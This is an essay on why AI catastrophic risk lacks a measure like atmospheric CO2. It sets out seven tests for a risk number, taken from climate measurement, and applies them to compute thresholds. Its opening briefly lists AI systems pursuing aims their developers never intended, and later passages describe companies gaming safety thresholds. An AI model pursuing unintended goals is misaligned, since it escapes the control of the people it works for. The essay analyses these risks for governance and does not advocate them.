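# Why AI catastrophic risk has no observable measure like atmospheric CO2

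## What the atmospheric CO2 reading does for climate risk

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes death, destruction or loss of freedom on a very large scale. Discussions usually cover three ways this could happen: people misuse AI, for example to build biological weapons; AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend; or a few people use AI to gain control over everyone else. No instrument measures this risk. Researchers, companies and governments have instead proposed numbers to stand in for it, such as the computing power used to train an AI model or the model's scores on tests of ability.

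Climate policy centres on a physical quantity, the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. Laboratories measure it very precisely, and physicists can estimate roughly how much warming follows from it. Economists try to estimate the harm from that warming, with far less success. The seven tests that a proposed AI number has to pass come from this chain, including the places where the CO2 reading is less useful than its reputation suggests.

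### Stocks, flows and state variables

A stock is the amount of something present at a given moment, and a flow is an amount added to or removed from it over time. CO2 in the air is a stock, which scientists measure in billions of tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt). Emissions are a flow into it, and uptake by plants and seawater is a flow out, both measured in Gt per year.

A bank can work out next month's balance from this month's balance and the coming deposits and withdrawals. It does not need the account's history, because the present balance already reflects everything in it that matters. The balance is a state variable, a quantity whose present value, together with future inputs, is enough to work out how the system will develop.

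A regulator can use a state variable only if they can find out its value. A quantity is observable if someone can measure it directly or infer it reliably from things they can measure. The oil left in a field governs the field's future output, but nobody can measure it directly, so engineers infer it from pressure and flow and are sometimes badly wrong. Instruments can measure the stock of CO2 in the atmosphere directly.

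Atmospheric CO2 is one of several state variables that affect future climate. The others include the heat and carbon already in the ocean and the carbon in soils and forests, and climate models include all of them. The CO2 reading is so useful because it alone provides most of the information needed to predict what happens next.

### Keeling's record

Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring CO2 on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in March 1958. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) started measuring it there in May 1974, and both series have continued since, according to NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2026). The unit is parts per million (ppm), the number of CO2 molecules in every million molecules of dry air. The observatory is at 3,400 metres, and its staff include only the hours when clean background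 air is passing the summit in their averages.

Two laboratories measuring the same air can check each other's results. *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (Scripps Institution of Oceanography, 2025) gives monthly means for May 2025 of 430.2 ppm from Scripps and 430.5 ppm from NOAA. The measurement also does not depend on a single site. When Mauna Loa erupted in November 2022 and cut off the observatory, NOAA took its readings from Maunakea, about 21 miles to the north, until the following July.

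The mean CO2 level at Mauna Loa can differ from the global mean, so NOAA also collects air every week at remote sites around the world. *Trends in globally-averaged CO2 determined from NOAA Global Monitoring Laboratory measurements* (Lan, Tans and Thoning, 2025) describes how NOAA fits a smooth curve to each marine site's readings, arranges the smoothed values by latitude at 48 points in the year, and averages them across latitudes. The global mean for 2025 was 425.62 ppm, give or take 0.05, according to NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026). Air bubbles in ice cores indicate that the level was 270 to 280 ppm from the end of the last ice age until about 1850, so the present level is roughly 50% higher than at any time in the history of agriculture before industrialization.

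Bacastow and Keeling, in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Concentration and the Observed Airborne Fraction*, called the yearly increase in atmospheric CO2 "one of the better determined observations" in a field with few firm numbers. The flows of carbon into and out of the atmosphere are less well determined.

### One year's emissions, in ppm

Each year a large group of scientists, the Global Carbon Project, draws up accounts for the world's CO2. Friedlingstein, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, balance them like this:

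fossil emissions + land-use emissions = growth in the air + ocean uptake + land uptake + imbalance

Land-use emissions come mostly from clearing forests. The last term is there because scientists estimate the flows separately, and the estimates never match exactly. From 2015 to 2024, the left-hand side averaged about 41 Gt of CO2 a year. On the right, about 20.5 Gt stayed in the air, the ocean took up 11.7 Gt and the land 8.8 Gt.

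The budget converts tonnes to ppm at a fixed rate. One ppm of CO2 across the whole atmosphere contains 2.124 Gt of carbon, and a tonne of carbon makes 3.664 tonnes of CO2, so 1 ppm corresponds to about 7.8 Gt of CO2. If people emitted 40 Gt of CO2 in a year and all of it stayed in the air, the concentration would rise by 40 / 7.8, or 5.1 ppm. On long-run average, a little under half stays. At 45%, 18 Gt remains and the concentration rises by 2.3 ppm.

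The share of emitted CO2 that stays in the atmosphere, which climate scientists call the airborne fraction, varies. The decade averages in the budget are about 43% from the 1960s through the 2010s, and 50% for 2015 to 2024, but the share varies much more from year to year. In 2024 people emitted about 42.4 Gt and the concentration rose by a record 3.73 ppm, which is 29 Gt, or 68% of emissions. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts 2025 emissions at 42.8 Gt, but NOAA measured a rise of only 2.06 ppm, which is 16 Gt, or 37%. Emissions had hardly changed, but anyone judging them by the annual rise in concentration would have thought they had fallen by almost half. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), an El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had weakened the uptake of carbon by tropical land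 in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 the land's uptake rebounded to the highest on record.

The reading is a poor guide to a single year's flow, but the level of CO2 is very predictable. *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues, gives a forecast rise of 2.37 ppm from 2025 to 2026, allowing for the effect of Pacific conditions on the land. The error is 0.55 ppm either way, nearly a quarter of the rise. The forecast level, 429.4 ppm, has an error of only 0.6 ppm, about one part in 700, because almost all of next year's CO2 is already in the air.

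Scientists know the flows of carbon much less precisely than the stock in the air. Friedlingstein and colleagues put land-use emissions for 2024 at 1.3 Gt of carbon with an uncertainty of 0.7 Gt, more than half the estimate. Their carbon budget for that year failed to balance by 1.7 Gt of carbon, or about 6 Gt of CO2. They suspect that they overestimated total uptake or the growth in atmospheric CO2, and a satellite-based growth figure would close a good part of the gap. Over the whole decade the imbalance is close to zero. Scientists can spot such errors because they measure CO2 in the air. If the estimated sources and sinks do not add up to the measured rise, at least one estimate is wrong.

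The CO2 concentration can keep rising while emissions fall, because the concentration is a stock and emissions are a flow that adds to it. Fossil-fuel emissions are on course to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 Gt, while the concentration is on course to reach a record 427.7 ppm. Cutting emissions slows the rise, but the concentration would level off only if emissions fell far enough for the oceans and the land to absorb all of them.

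### From ppm to warming

CO2 warms the planet by absorbing heat that would otherwise escape to space. Climate scientists express the effect as radiative forcing, the extra heat retained per square metre of the Earth's surface compared with 1750, in watts per square metre (W/m²). The textbook formula for CO2 is

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C0)

where C is the present concentration, C0 is the concentration in 1750, about 278 ppm, and ln is the natural logarithm. Put in 425.6 ppm and the answer is about 2.3 W/m². NOAA now uses a more elaborate version, in which the multiplier in front of the logarithm changes slightly with the levels of CO2 and nitrous oxide, and gets 2.37. These formulas carry an uncertainty of about 10%.

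Because of the logarithm, each extra ppm adds less forcing than the one before. One more ppm adds about 0.019 W/m² at 278 ppm and about 0.013 W/m² at today's level, so the 2.3 ppm from the 40 Gt year adds around 0.03 W/m². Every doubling adds the same amount, 5.35 × ln 2, or 3.7 W/m².

The next step needs climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the concentration doubled and stayed there. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a best estimate of 3°C in its Sixth Assessment in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. A concentration of 425.6 ppm is 61% of the way to a doubling on the logarithmic scale, so if it stayed there it would eventually bring about 1.8°C of warming, or 1.5 to 2.5°C over the likely range. This is the first step with a wide error, which comes from clouds and other responses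 of the climate, since the forcing itself is fairly well known.

"Eventually" means centuries, because the deep ocean warms slowly. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming since the late nineteenth century had reached 1.37°C in 2025. That figure includes the warming from methane and other gases and the cooling from fine particles released by burning fuel and forests.

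A second way to estimate warming from emissions uses the total CO2 that people have ever emitted instead of the concentration. People often confuse it with the first. Warming from CO2 rises almost in a straight line with that total, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 Gt. One year's emissions of 40 Gt add 0.018°C. The 2,730 Gt that people emitted from 1850 to 2024 gives 1.2°C, which roughly matches the CO2 part of the warming so far.

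Warming rises roughly in a straight line with cumulative emissions, even though it rises logarithmically with CO2 concentration, because several effects roughly cancel. Each extra ppm traps less additional heat than the last, but the ocean and land absorb a smaller share of each new tonne as emissions accumulate, and the ocean's slow uptake of heat also affects the balance. A tonne emitted today therefore adds about as much warming as a tonne emitted in 1950. Climate models and the historical record support this approximation over the range that matters for policy. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

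Temperature follows cumulative CO2 emissions more closely than it follows the concentration of CO2 in the air. Of the 2,730 Gt emitted, only about 1,130 Gt is still in the air as an excess over the 1750 level. If all emissions stopped tomorrow, the concentration would begin to fall as the ocean kept absorbing CO2, but the cumulative total would not change, and the temperature would stay roughly constant for some decades.

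Nobody can observe cumulative CO2 emissions, the quantity with the simplest link to warming. Friedlingstein and colleagues reconstruct the total since 1850 from energy statistics and land-use models, with an uncertainty of ±240 Gt, or nearly 9%. Instruments measure atmospheric CO2 directly, but its link to warming is more complicated. Climate policy can work despite this because the carbon budget relates the two quantities, so an error in one tends to show up when it is checked against the other.

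Cumulative emissions make it possible to calculate a "remaining carbon budget", the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. Forster and colleagues calculate it for 1.5°C. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016 to 2025, and they expect other gases and particles to add 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for CO2. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2, that allows about 360 Gt from the middle of that decade. Subtracting some 220 Gt, nearly all of it emitted since then, leaves about 135 Gt. Their published figure, for an even chance of staying under 1.5°C, is 130 Gt from the start of 2026, a little over three years of emissions.

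The exact number is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimated 170 Gt from the same starting date, and in November 2026 the Global Carbon Project estimated 150 Gt. The budget can also move up or down by around 200 Gt, more than the entire remaining budget, depending on how much the world cuts its non-CO2 emissions. For 2°C, where about 1,000 Gt remains, the same uncertainty matters much less.

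### Adding different gases together

CO2 is the largest cause of warming but not the only one. NOAA's figures for 2025 are 2.37 W/m² from CO2, 0.57 from methane, 0.23 from nitrous oxide and about 0.42 from industrial gases that include the old refrigerants. Scientists can add these together because they all change the same physical quantity, the heat retained per square metre. The total is 3.59 W/m². By the CO2 formula, CO2 alone would trap that much heat at a concentration of 278 × e^(3.59/5.35), or about 544 ppm. NOAA publishes that number as the CO2-equivalent concentration for the year.

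The warming effects of the gases don't add up exactly. Methane and nitrous oxide absorb heat at some of the same wavelengths, so the formula for each includes the concentration of the other. Particles complicate the sum more. They cool the planet by nearly 1 W/m², with wide uncertainty, which brings the total human effect down to about 3.1 W/m². But this cooling is measured in the same unit as the warming from the gases, so it can be subtracted in the same sum.

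Policy mostly deals with emissions, and comparing emissions of different gases requires choosing a time period. Methane breaks down in the air after a decade or so, while a good part of any CO2 emitted today will still be there in centuries. A tonne of methane therefore traps a lot of heat early on and very little later. The IPCC compares the two gases by dividing the heat a tonne of methane traps over a set period by the heat a tonne of CO2 traps over the same period. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of CO2 over 100 years and about 81 tonnes over 20 years.

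The period over which the warming from different gases is compared makes a large difference to the emissions total. Using the 100-year weights, Forster and colleagues put the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at 56.8 Gt of CO2-equivalent, of which methane was 9.3 Gt, or 16%. With the 20-year weight, the same methane would count as about 27 Gt and make up more than a third of the total, if the other gases kept their weights. A country with many cattle therefore looks much worse on the 20-year scale. Both weights can be calculated from physics, but the choice between them depends on how much the people choosing care about the next two decades compared with the rest of the century. Governments settled on 100 years by agreement.

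Even the standard unit for climate involves a limited value judgement, the choice of a 100-year period. Anyone who prefers a different period can recalculate from the same measurements, and total forcing at any given moment does not depend on a period.

### From warming to harm

A damage function is a formula that converts a level of hazard, here degrees of warming, into an amount of harm, usually a percentage of the world's economic output. It is the weakest step in estimating climate harm from CO2, and its weakness would be familiar to people who model AI risk.

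The best-known example comes from DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. In the 2016 version, the share of economic output lost is 0.00236 × T², where T is warming in °C, which gives 2.1% at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. In the 2023 version, Nordhaus and Lint Barrage raised the coefficient by almost half, which increased the loss at 3°C to 3.1%.

Modelers often assume that economic damage rises with the square of warming because that curve is convenient, but no theory requires it. In 2012 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proposed a different curve, which gives about the same loss of output at 2°C, around 1%, but a 50% loss at 6°C, where the squared curve gives about 9%. Observations can't show which curve is right, because the world has warmed by only a little over 1°C.

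Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner (2017) tried to improve on earlier damage figures by pooling the existing estimates of global damage. They found that many studies had reused or updated another study's number, and that this duplication had distorted earlier summaries. After removing the duplicates and adjusting for differences in method, they estimated a loss of 7 to 8% of output at 3°C of warming, or 9 to 10% with catastrophic risks included. These losses are three to four times what DICE gave at the time. Their result depends on the quality of the underlying studies, and there are few of them.

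Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024) studied the economic damage from warming using the temperature of the whole planet, whereas most earlier work compared a country's growth in its own hot and cool years. They chose global temperature because it is much more closely correlated with storms, extreme heat and other damaging weather. They estimated that a rise of 1°C lowers world output by 12%. That is several times larger than earlier estimates, and it implies that each tonne of CO2 does more than $1,000 of harm. However, the world has only one economic history, so the estimate rests on few independent events. A brief warm spell may also have quite different effects from a lasting change to which people can adapt.

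Emitting 40 Gt of CO2 in a year adds 0.018°C of warming. With world output at roughly $110 trillion a year and warming at its present level, the 2023 DICE formula puts the resulting loss at about $19 billion of output a year, while Bilal and Känzig's 12% puts it at about $240 billion. The estimates of harm differ by a factor of more than twelve, even though the tonnes, ppm and degrees are the same.

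A 2024 study in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, which central banks used in their climate scenarios, estimated that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income by mid-century, compared with a world without climate change. Critics then found that the result relied heavily on faulty economic data for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s. Without that country, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Another critic pointed out that the method wrongly treated neighbouring regions as independent, which made the uncertainty look too small. The three researchers' corrected mid-century estimate was fairly close to the original, at 17% with a wider range, but they accepted that the changes were too large for a correction notice, and *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. A few years of data from one country should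 not be able to change a global estimate as much as they changed the one for 2100, and nothing similar could happen to NOAA's global mean for CO2.

In 2013 the MIT economist Robert Pindyck wrote that the damage functions in most climate-economy models were "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". That criticism would be too harsh today, since there is now a good deal of empirical work. But the new work has widened the range of estimates, and his deeper complaint holds. Nobody has observed an economy under 4 or 5°C of global warming, so any formula for that range is a guess. Pindyck still favoured a carbon tax. He thought the case for it should rest on the chance of a catastrophe, stated openly as a matter of judgement, rather than on a curve that makes the judgement look more precise than it is.

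In practice, governments have avoided the problem by limiting warming without putting a figure on damage. The 2015 Paris Agreement sets the limits at well below 2°C and, if possible, 1.5°C. Negotiators chose them by arguing about how much warming was too much, using scientific evidence on particular harms. Scientists can convert a temperature limit into a budget in tonnes of CO2, and anyone with an air sampler can check whether atmospheric CO2 is still rising.

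## The tests a proposed AI number has to pass

A number can be useful without doing everything the CO2 reading does, and the tests it has to pass depend on its use. An alarm only has to go off when danger rises, as a smoke detector does without measuring the amount of smoke. A trend line has to show whether something is speeding up or slowing down, so the size of the gaps between readings has to be meaningful, as well as their order. A trigger for scrutiny is a threshold above which a model gets inspections or extra safeguards. The number used for it has to sort models roughly by danger and be hard to manipulate, since some companies will try to stay just under the threshold. The most demanding use is as a measure of total risk, from which people could work out how much risk there is, who added it and what will follow.

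One number often serves several of these uses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) fits a trend line to each company's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It then uses the line to define a trigger, which is met when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The paper describes benchmark scores as imperfect but the only viable way at present to measure the speed of progress objectively.

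Evidence that is good enough for one use may be too weak for another, so *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects a universal accuracy threshold. Assessors have to weigh the evidence against the particular claim, the severity of a mistake and the chance of reversing it. Only a measure of total risk has to pass all seven of the tests that follow.

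### Test 1: an agreed definition that outsiders can measure

The CO2 reading can be defined in one line, and any laboratory with the right instrument can take it. Laboratories calibrate against a common standard, cylinders of air whose CO2 content NOAA has established. The standard changes now and then. According to NOAA's *co2 scale*, the current version gives readings about 0.18 ppm higher than the previous one at 400 ppm. But the difference is nearly linear, so anyone can convert old readings to the new scale.

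A number fails this test if two competent groups get different values and cannot find out which is wrong, or if only the company that built a model can take the reading. AI numbers start at a disadvantage. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an AI capability as a "construct", a social science term for a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers have to infer it from test results, and they can check the inference by seeing whether tests of the same ability agree with each other more closely than with tests of something else. If scores on hard mathematics track scores on a history quiz as closely as they track other mathematics scores, there is little reason to think they measure mathematics in particular.

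Catastrophic risk is a construct too. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) analyses a 2023 policy from the AI company Anthropic that sorts models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. In Kasirzadeh's reading, the levels stand in for a risk that nobody can observe, and they are inferred from test results and from testers' attempts to make the model misbehave.

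### Test 2: a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members argued for seven years and never agreed. To resolve the disagreement, the Harvard psychologist Stevens suggested in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

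An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness runs from 1 to 10, but the step from 9 to 10 need not equal the step from 1 to 2, and any other numbers that kept the minerals in the same order would work equally well. Anthropic's safety levels are also ordinal.

An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as going from 20°C to 30°C, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C. Readings on an interval scale can be converted only by multiplying them all by the same positive constant and adding another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

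A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Kilograms, metres, kelvins and ppm are examples. One extra ppm is the same mass of CO2 whether the air holds 280 ppm or 425. Each extra ppm causes less warming than the one before, because warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, but physicists know the formula that connects the two.

Suppose a company releases one model a year and gives each a score that does nothing except rank them. The scores are invented.

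| Model | Year | Score | Score squared | Square root of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 100 | 3.2 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 400 | 4.5 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 900 | 5.5 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 1,600 | 6.3 |
| E | 5 | 50 | 2,500 | 7.1 |

The original scores rise by 10 a year, which looks like steady progress. The squared scores rise by 300, 500, 700 and then 900, which looks like accelerating progress. On the square-root scale, the yearly gain shrinks from 1.3 to about 0.75, which looks like slowing progress. All three columns rank the models identically, so if the score can only rank models, there is no reason to prefer one column to another.

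A trigger that depends on the size of the gaps between scores is just as vulnerable to rescaling. Replacing each score with ten raised to the power of a tenth of the score gives the five models 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The last gain is now 27 times the average of the three before it, so a rule that fires at five times that average would fire on model E. It would not fire on the original scores, where every gain is 10 points.

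A score that counts solved tasks has a true zero, and 50 tasks are twice as many as 25. But a model that solves 50 does not necessarily have twice the ability of one that solves 25, because the extra 25 tasks may be much harder or much easier than the others.

The same thing happens with real scores. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, and exponentially in their odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength. Both descriptions fit the same games because Elo is essentially the logarithm of the odds.

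Some conclusions survive a change of scale. Ord shows that if a measure grows without limit by a certain date, its logarithm does too. A fixed threshold also survives, because a model above it on one scale is above the converted threshold on any other scale that ranks the models in the same order. So a trigger can use a scale that only ranks models, as long as the threshold is a level and not a rate of progress.

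### Test 3: inflow, outflow and persistence

A quantity accumulates if it obeys a balance equation:

amount next year = amount this year + inflow − outflow

All the terms have to be in the same unit, and most of the amount has to last from one year to the next. CO2 easily meets both conditions, and the carbon budget is this equation with estimates filled in.

The world record for the mile lasts from year to year, but it is a maximum, not a stock. It changes only when someone runs faster, so it would stay the same if ten more runners matched it. Such a number can still show a useful trend, but it can't have a "remaining budget" because new contributions don't use anything up. Another sign that a number isn't a stock is that it jumps when somebody rewrites the test, with no inflow to explain the change.

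### Test 4: the same reading means the same prospects

The idea of sufficiency comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined a system's state as "the smallest collection of numbers" that one must specify now to predict its future behaviour. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963), he wrote that how particles in Newton's mechanics reached their present positions is "immaterial", just as an account's past transactions don't matter once one knows the balance.

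We can apply this test by comparing two cases with the same reading but different histories. If knowing the history would change the forecast, the reading is not sufficient. CO2 alone fails a strict version of the test, because a planet that has just reached 425 ppm has a good deal of warming still to come, while one that has stayed there for several thousand years has had nearly all of it. Including the heat and carbon in the ocean accounts for most of this difference, and scientists can measure or model both.

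Kalman wrote of a *collection* of numbers, and that collection need not be small. Suppose two AI models get the same score, but one runs on its developer's guarded servers and anyone can download the other. Most people would expect the two models to lead to different outcomes, so we would need at least one more number besides the score.

A state may also exist without anyone being able to see it. Control engineers often recover a hidden state from a system's outputs, the things they can measure, and Kalman worked out when this is possible. Take a car moving at constant speed, whose state is its position and its speed. Someone who sees only its position, once a second, reads

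first reading = position
second reading = position + speed × 1 second

and can solve for both unknowns. Someone who sees only the speedometer gets the same equation again and again. However long they watch, they cannot work out where the car is, because two cars a mile apart can give identical readings. Kalman's condition for a simple linear system amounts to this: the outputs have to supply as many independent equations as there are unknowns.

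The equations come from a model of how the state changes and how it produces the readings. The best scheme Kalman found for estimating a hidden state runs an exact copy of the system's dynamics, compares the predicted output with the measured output, and uses the difference to correct the estimate. If the model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. For example, if a car is at 0 metres and one second later at 30, a model that assumes constant speed gives a current speed of 30 metres per second. A model that assumes the driver was braking at 10 metres per second each second gives 25.

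More data does not always help us determine whether a system is stable. Kalman showed that, for some systems whose rules change over time, the full record of how outputs respond to inputs fits both a stable system and an unstable one.

Test scores could reveal a hidden quantity like AI risk, but only with a tested model of how that quantity produces the scores. At present researchers mostly have to assume such a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes that benchmark accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability.

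### Test 5: a link to harm

CO2 passes this test only in part, because estimates of the economic loss differ widely. But temperature, which is measurable, links the gas to the harm, so governments can set a limit in degrees without agreeing on those estimates.

A proposed number fails if its supporters cannot say what doubling it would do, or if harm could easily fall while the number rises. A correlation in past data is weaker evidence than a mechanism, because the catastrophes have not happened and so are not in the data.

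For AI, even the final outcome, catastrophe, has no agreed definition. Anthropic's 2023 policy described a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Kasirzadeh objects that nobody had properly justified choosing those figures over others, and that "directly" leaves out long causal chains, such as AI setting off an arms race between countries.

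### Test 6: contributions that add up

The lengths of two rods laid end to end add up, and so do tonnes of CO2. A tonne from a power station in Poland and a tonne from a burning forest in Brazil make two tonnes, so governments can set a total and divide it among countries or companies.

Temperature is a good measurement even though it doesn't add. Two pans of water at 40°C, poured together, are still at 40°C. Stevens thought that scientists gave physical addition too much prominence, and showed that one could construct a scale of weight without ever putting two weights in the same pan of a balance. So a number that fails the addition test may be fine as an alarm or a trend line, but nobody can use it to cap the total or work out each contributor's share.

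Kasirzadeh describes two risks that measuring one model at a time would miss. Several models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, might exceed it together, because an attacker can combine models that each passed their safety tests. Automation across many parts of the economy could also build up into a catastrophe that no single system would cause.

### Test 7: resistance to gaming

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it is used as a target.

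*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant. A basketball coach who picks players by height can illustrate all four. In the regressional kind, height is only partly related to skill, so the tallest players will on average be less skilled than their height suggests. In the extremal kind, the relationship breaks down outside the usual range. Somebody 2.5 metres tall, for example, probably has an illness that makes running difficult. In the causal kind, the coach gives the team thick-soled shoes, which make the players taller but no better at basketball. In the adversarial kind, applicants who know the rule stand on tiptoe to seem taller.

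*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes only the cases that score highest on a measure, say the top 1%. Even if the measure and the goal are closely correlated across all cases, the correlation can vanish or turn negative among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that much depends on the gap between measure and goal. If that gap is occasionally enormous, picking the highest scores mostly selects cases with enormous gaps.

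An AI number fails if someone can change it without changing the risk. The CO2 concentration is almost immune to this kind of manipulation, because nobody can shift the global mean without adding or removing billions of tonnes of gas. A government can leave a leaking pipeline out of its emissions report, but the world's reports together have to be consistent with the concentration measured in the air. The definitions behind an AI number are also open to manipulation. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a company that argues for a higher death toll in the definition of a catastrophe so that its own model falls into a lower risk class.

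The risk of cheating depends on how the number is used. People have little reason to manipulate a trend line with no consequences, but a strong reason to manipulate a trigger that can delay a product.

### Are the tests too strict?

One could object that hardly any useful number would pass these tests. CO2 itself only roughly passes the harm test, and governments steer economies by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, even though GDP is not a physical stock.

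GDP does quite well on some of the tests. Statisticians calculate it by written international rules, and the value that each firm adds sums to the national total. But it is a flow, so it fails on accumulation. It also fails on sufficiency, since two countries with the same GDP can have very different debts and prospects, and it is only loosely linked to how well people live. It remains valuable because people mostly use it to track output over time. It is a poor gauge of the risk of a financial crash, since American output was still growing in 2007, the year before the worst of the banking crisis.

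Strictly speaking, psychologists should not average scores that only rank people. Stevens saw that they did so anyway, often with fruitful results, and thought that banning the practice would probably serve no good purpose. He advised them to be careful with their conclusions.

The objection is therefore a good defence of an AI number that people use the way they use GDP. It does not support the claim that a number does for AI risk what ppm does for climate, because that is a claim about total risk. Such a number need not be perfect, but it should do about as well as CO2 on the seven tests. It could fall far short on harm, somewhat short on sufficiency and only slightly short on the other five.

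## Testing computing power

If any measure of AI risk works like atmospheric CO2, it should be computing power, or "compute", because it is the most physical one proposed. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and somebody has to buy the chips and pay for the electricity.

### Three quantities with one name

People use "compute" for at least three quantities, and an argument that holds for one of them often fails for another.

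Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Outsiders estimated in 2023 that OpenAI had used 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its best model at the time.

The chip stock is the combined capacity of all AI chips in operation, in FLOP per second. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares an amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. On that comparison, a chip's capacity corresponds to the car's speed.

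Cumulative computation is every FLOP that anyone has ever run, for any purpose.

Capacity and time together give training compute. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. Suppose a company runs 50,000 of them at 40% of that maximum:

50,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

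### How the chip stock grows

The chip stock obeys a balance equation, just as CO2 does:

capacity next quarter = capacity this quarter + new chips − retired chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the inflow of computing power, measured by the AI chips sold each quarter, had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate it doubles every nine months, which is slower than during the surge of 2023.

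At this growth rate, retiring old chips hardly changes total capacity. Chips sold in the last twelve months make up 60% of all the capacity ever sold, and chips more than four years old make up less than 3%. If owners scrapped all the chips in that older group tomorrow, new sales would replace the lost capacity in about ten days.

If chip sales stopped growing, the stock would keep rising until as many chips went out of service each year as came in, as with CO2. But chips wear out or become uneconomic within years, far sooner than CO2 leaves the air, so a limit on chip sales would bring the stock down much sooner than a limit on emissions would bring down CO2.

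The world total is a poor measure of the compute used by the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's research, training and service to users took only 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Chip sales records don't show how much each developer uses either, because some developers mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the compute each developer uses separately from what it owns.

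Cumulative computation is only superficially similar to cumulative emissions, though it looks like the closest match because it only ever goes up. Tonnes of CO2 from different years count about equally towards warming, but a FLOP achieves far more now than it did ten years ago because developers have found better training methods. Research on language models has estimated that such improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate had held for a decade, one FLOP today would do the work of about 10,000 FLOP from 2016. A total of FLOP from different years therefore needs adjusting for these improvements, just as a total of money from different years needs adjusting for inflation.

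### Compute as AI's carbon

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) is the most explicit attempt to copy climate policy. Nardo admired how the 2°C target had given governments with different motives one measurable goal, and wanted the same for AI. The paper proposes that the size of training runs should grow by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year from 2020 to 2050. That limits growth to 58% a year, or a hundredfold each decade. Training runs were then growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, a little more than tripling annually.

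Nardo turned the rate into a yearly cap on the largest permitted run, starting from 10^24 FLOP in 2022:

log10(cap) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The cap is 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026, 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. GPT-4 would not have been allowed until March 2029. Nardo set the starting point in the past because a cap that started from the day of signing would reward anyone who delayed the negotiations while building bigger models.

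The arithmetic is simple, but the cap limits the size of each training run, whereas a carbon budget limits total emissions. Any number of companies could train any number of models just below the cap, so it is more like a limit on the size of power stations.

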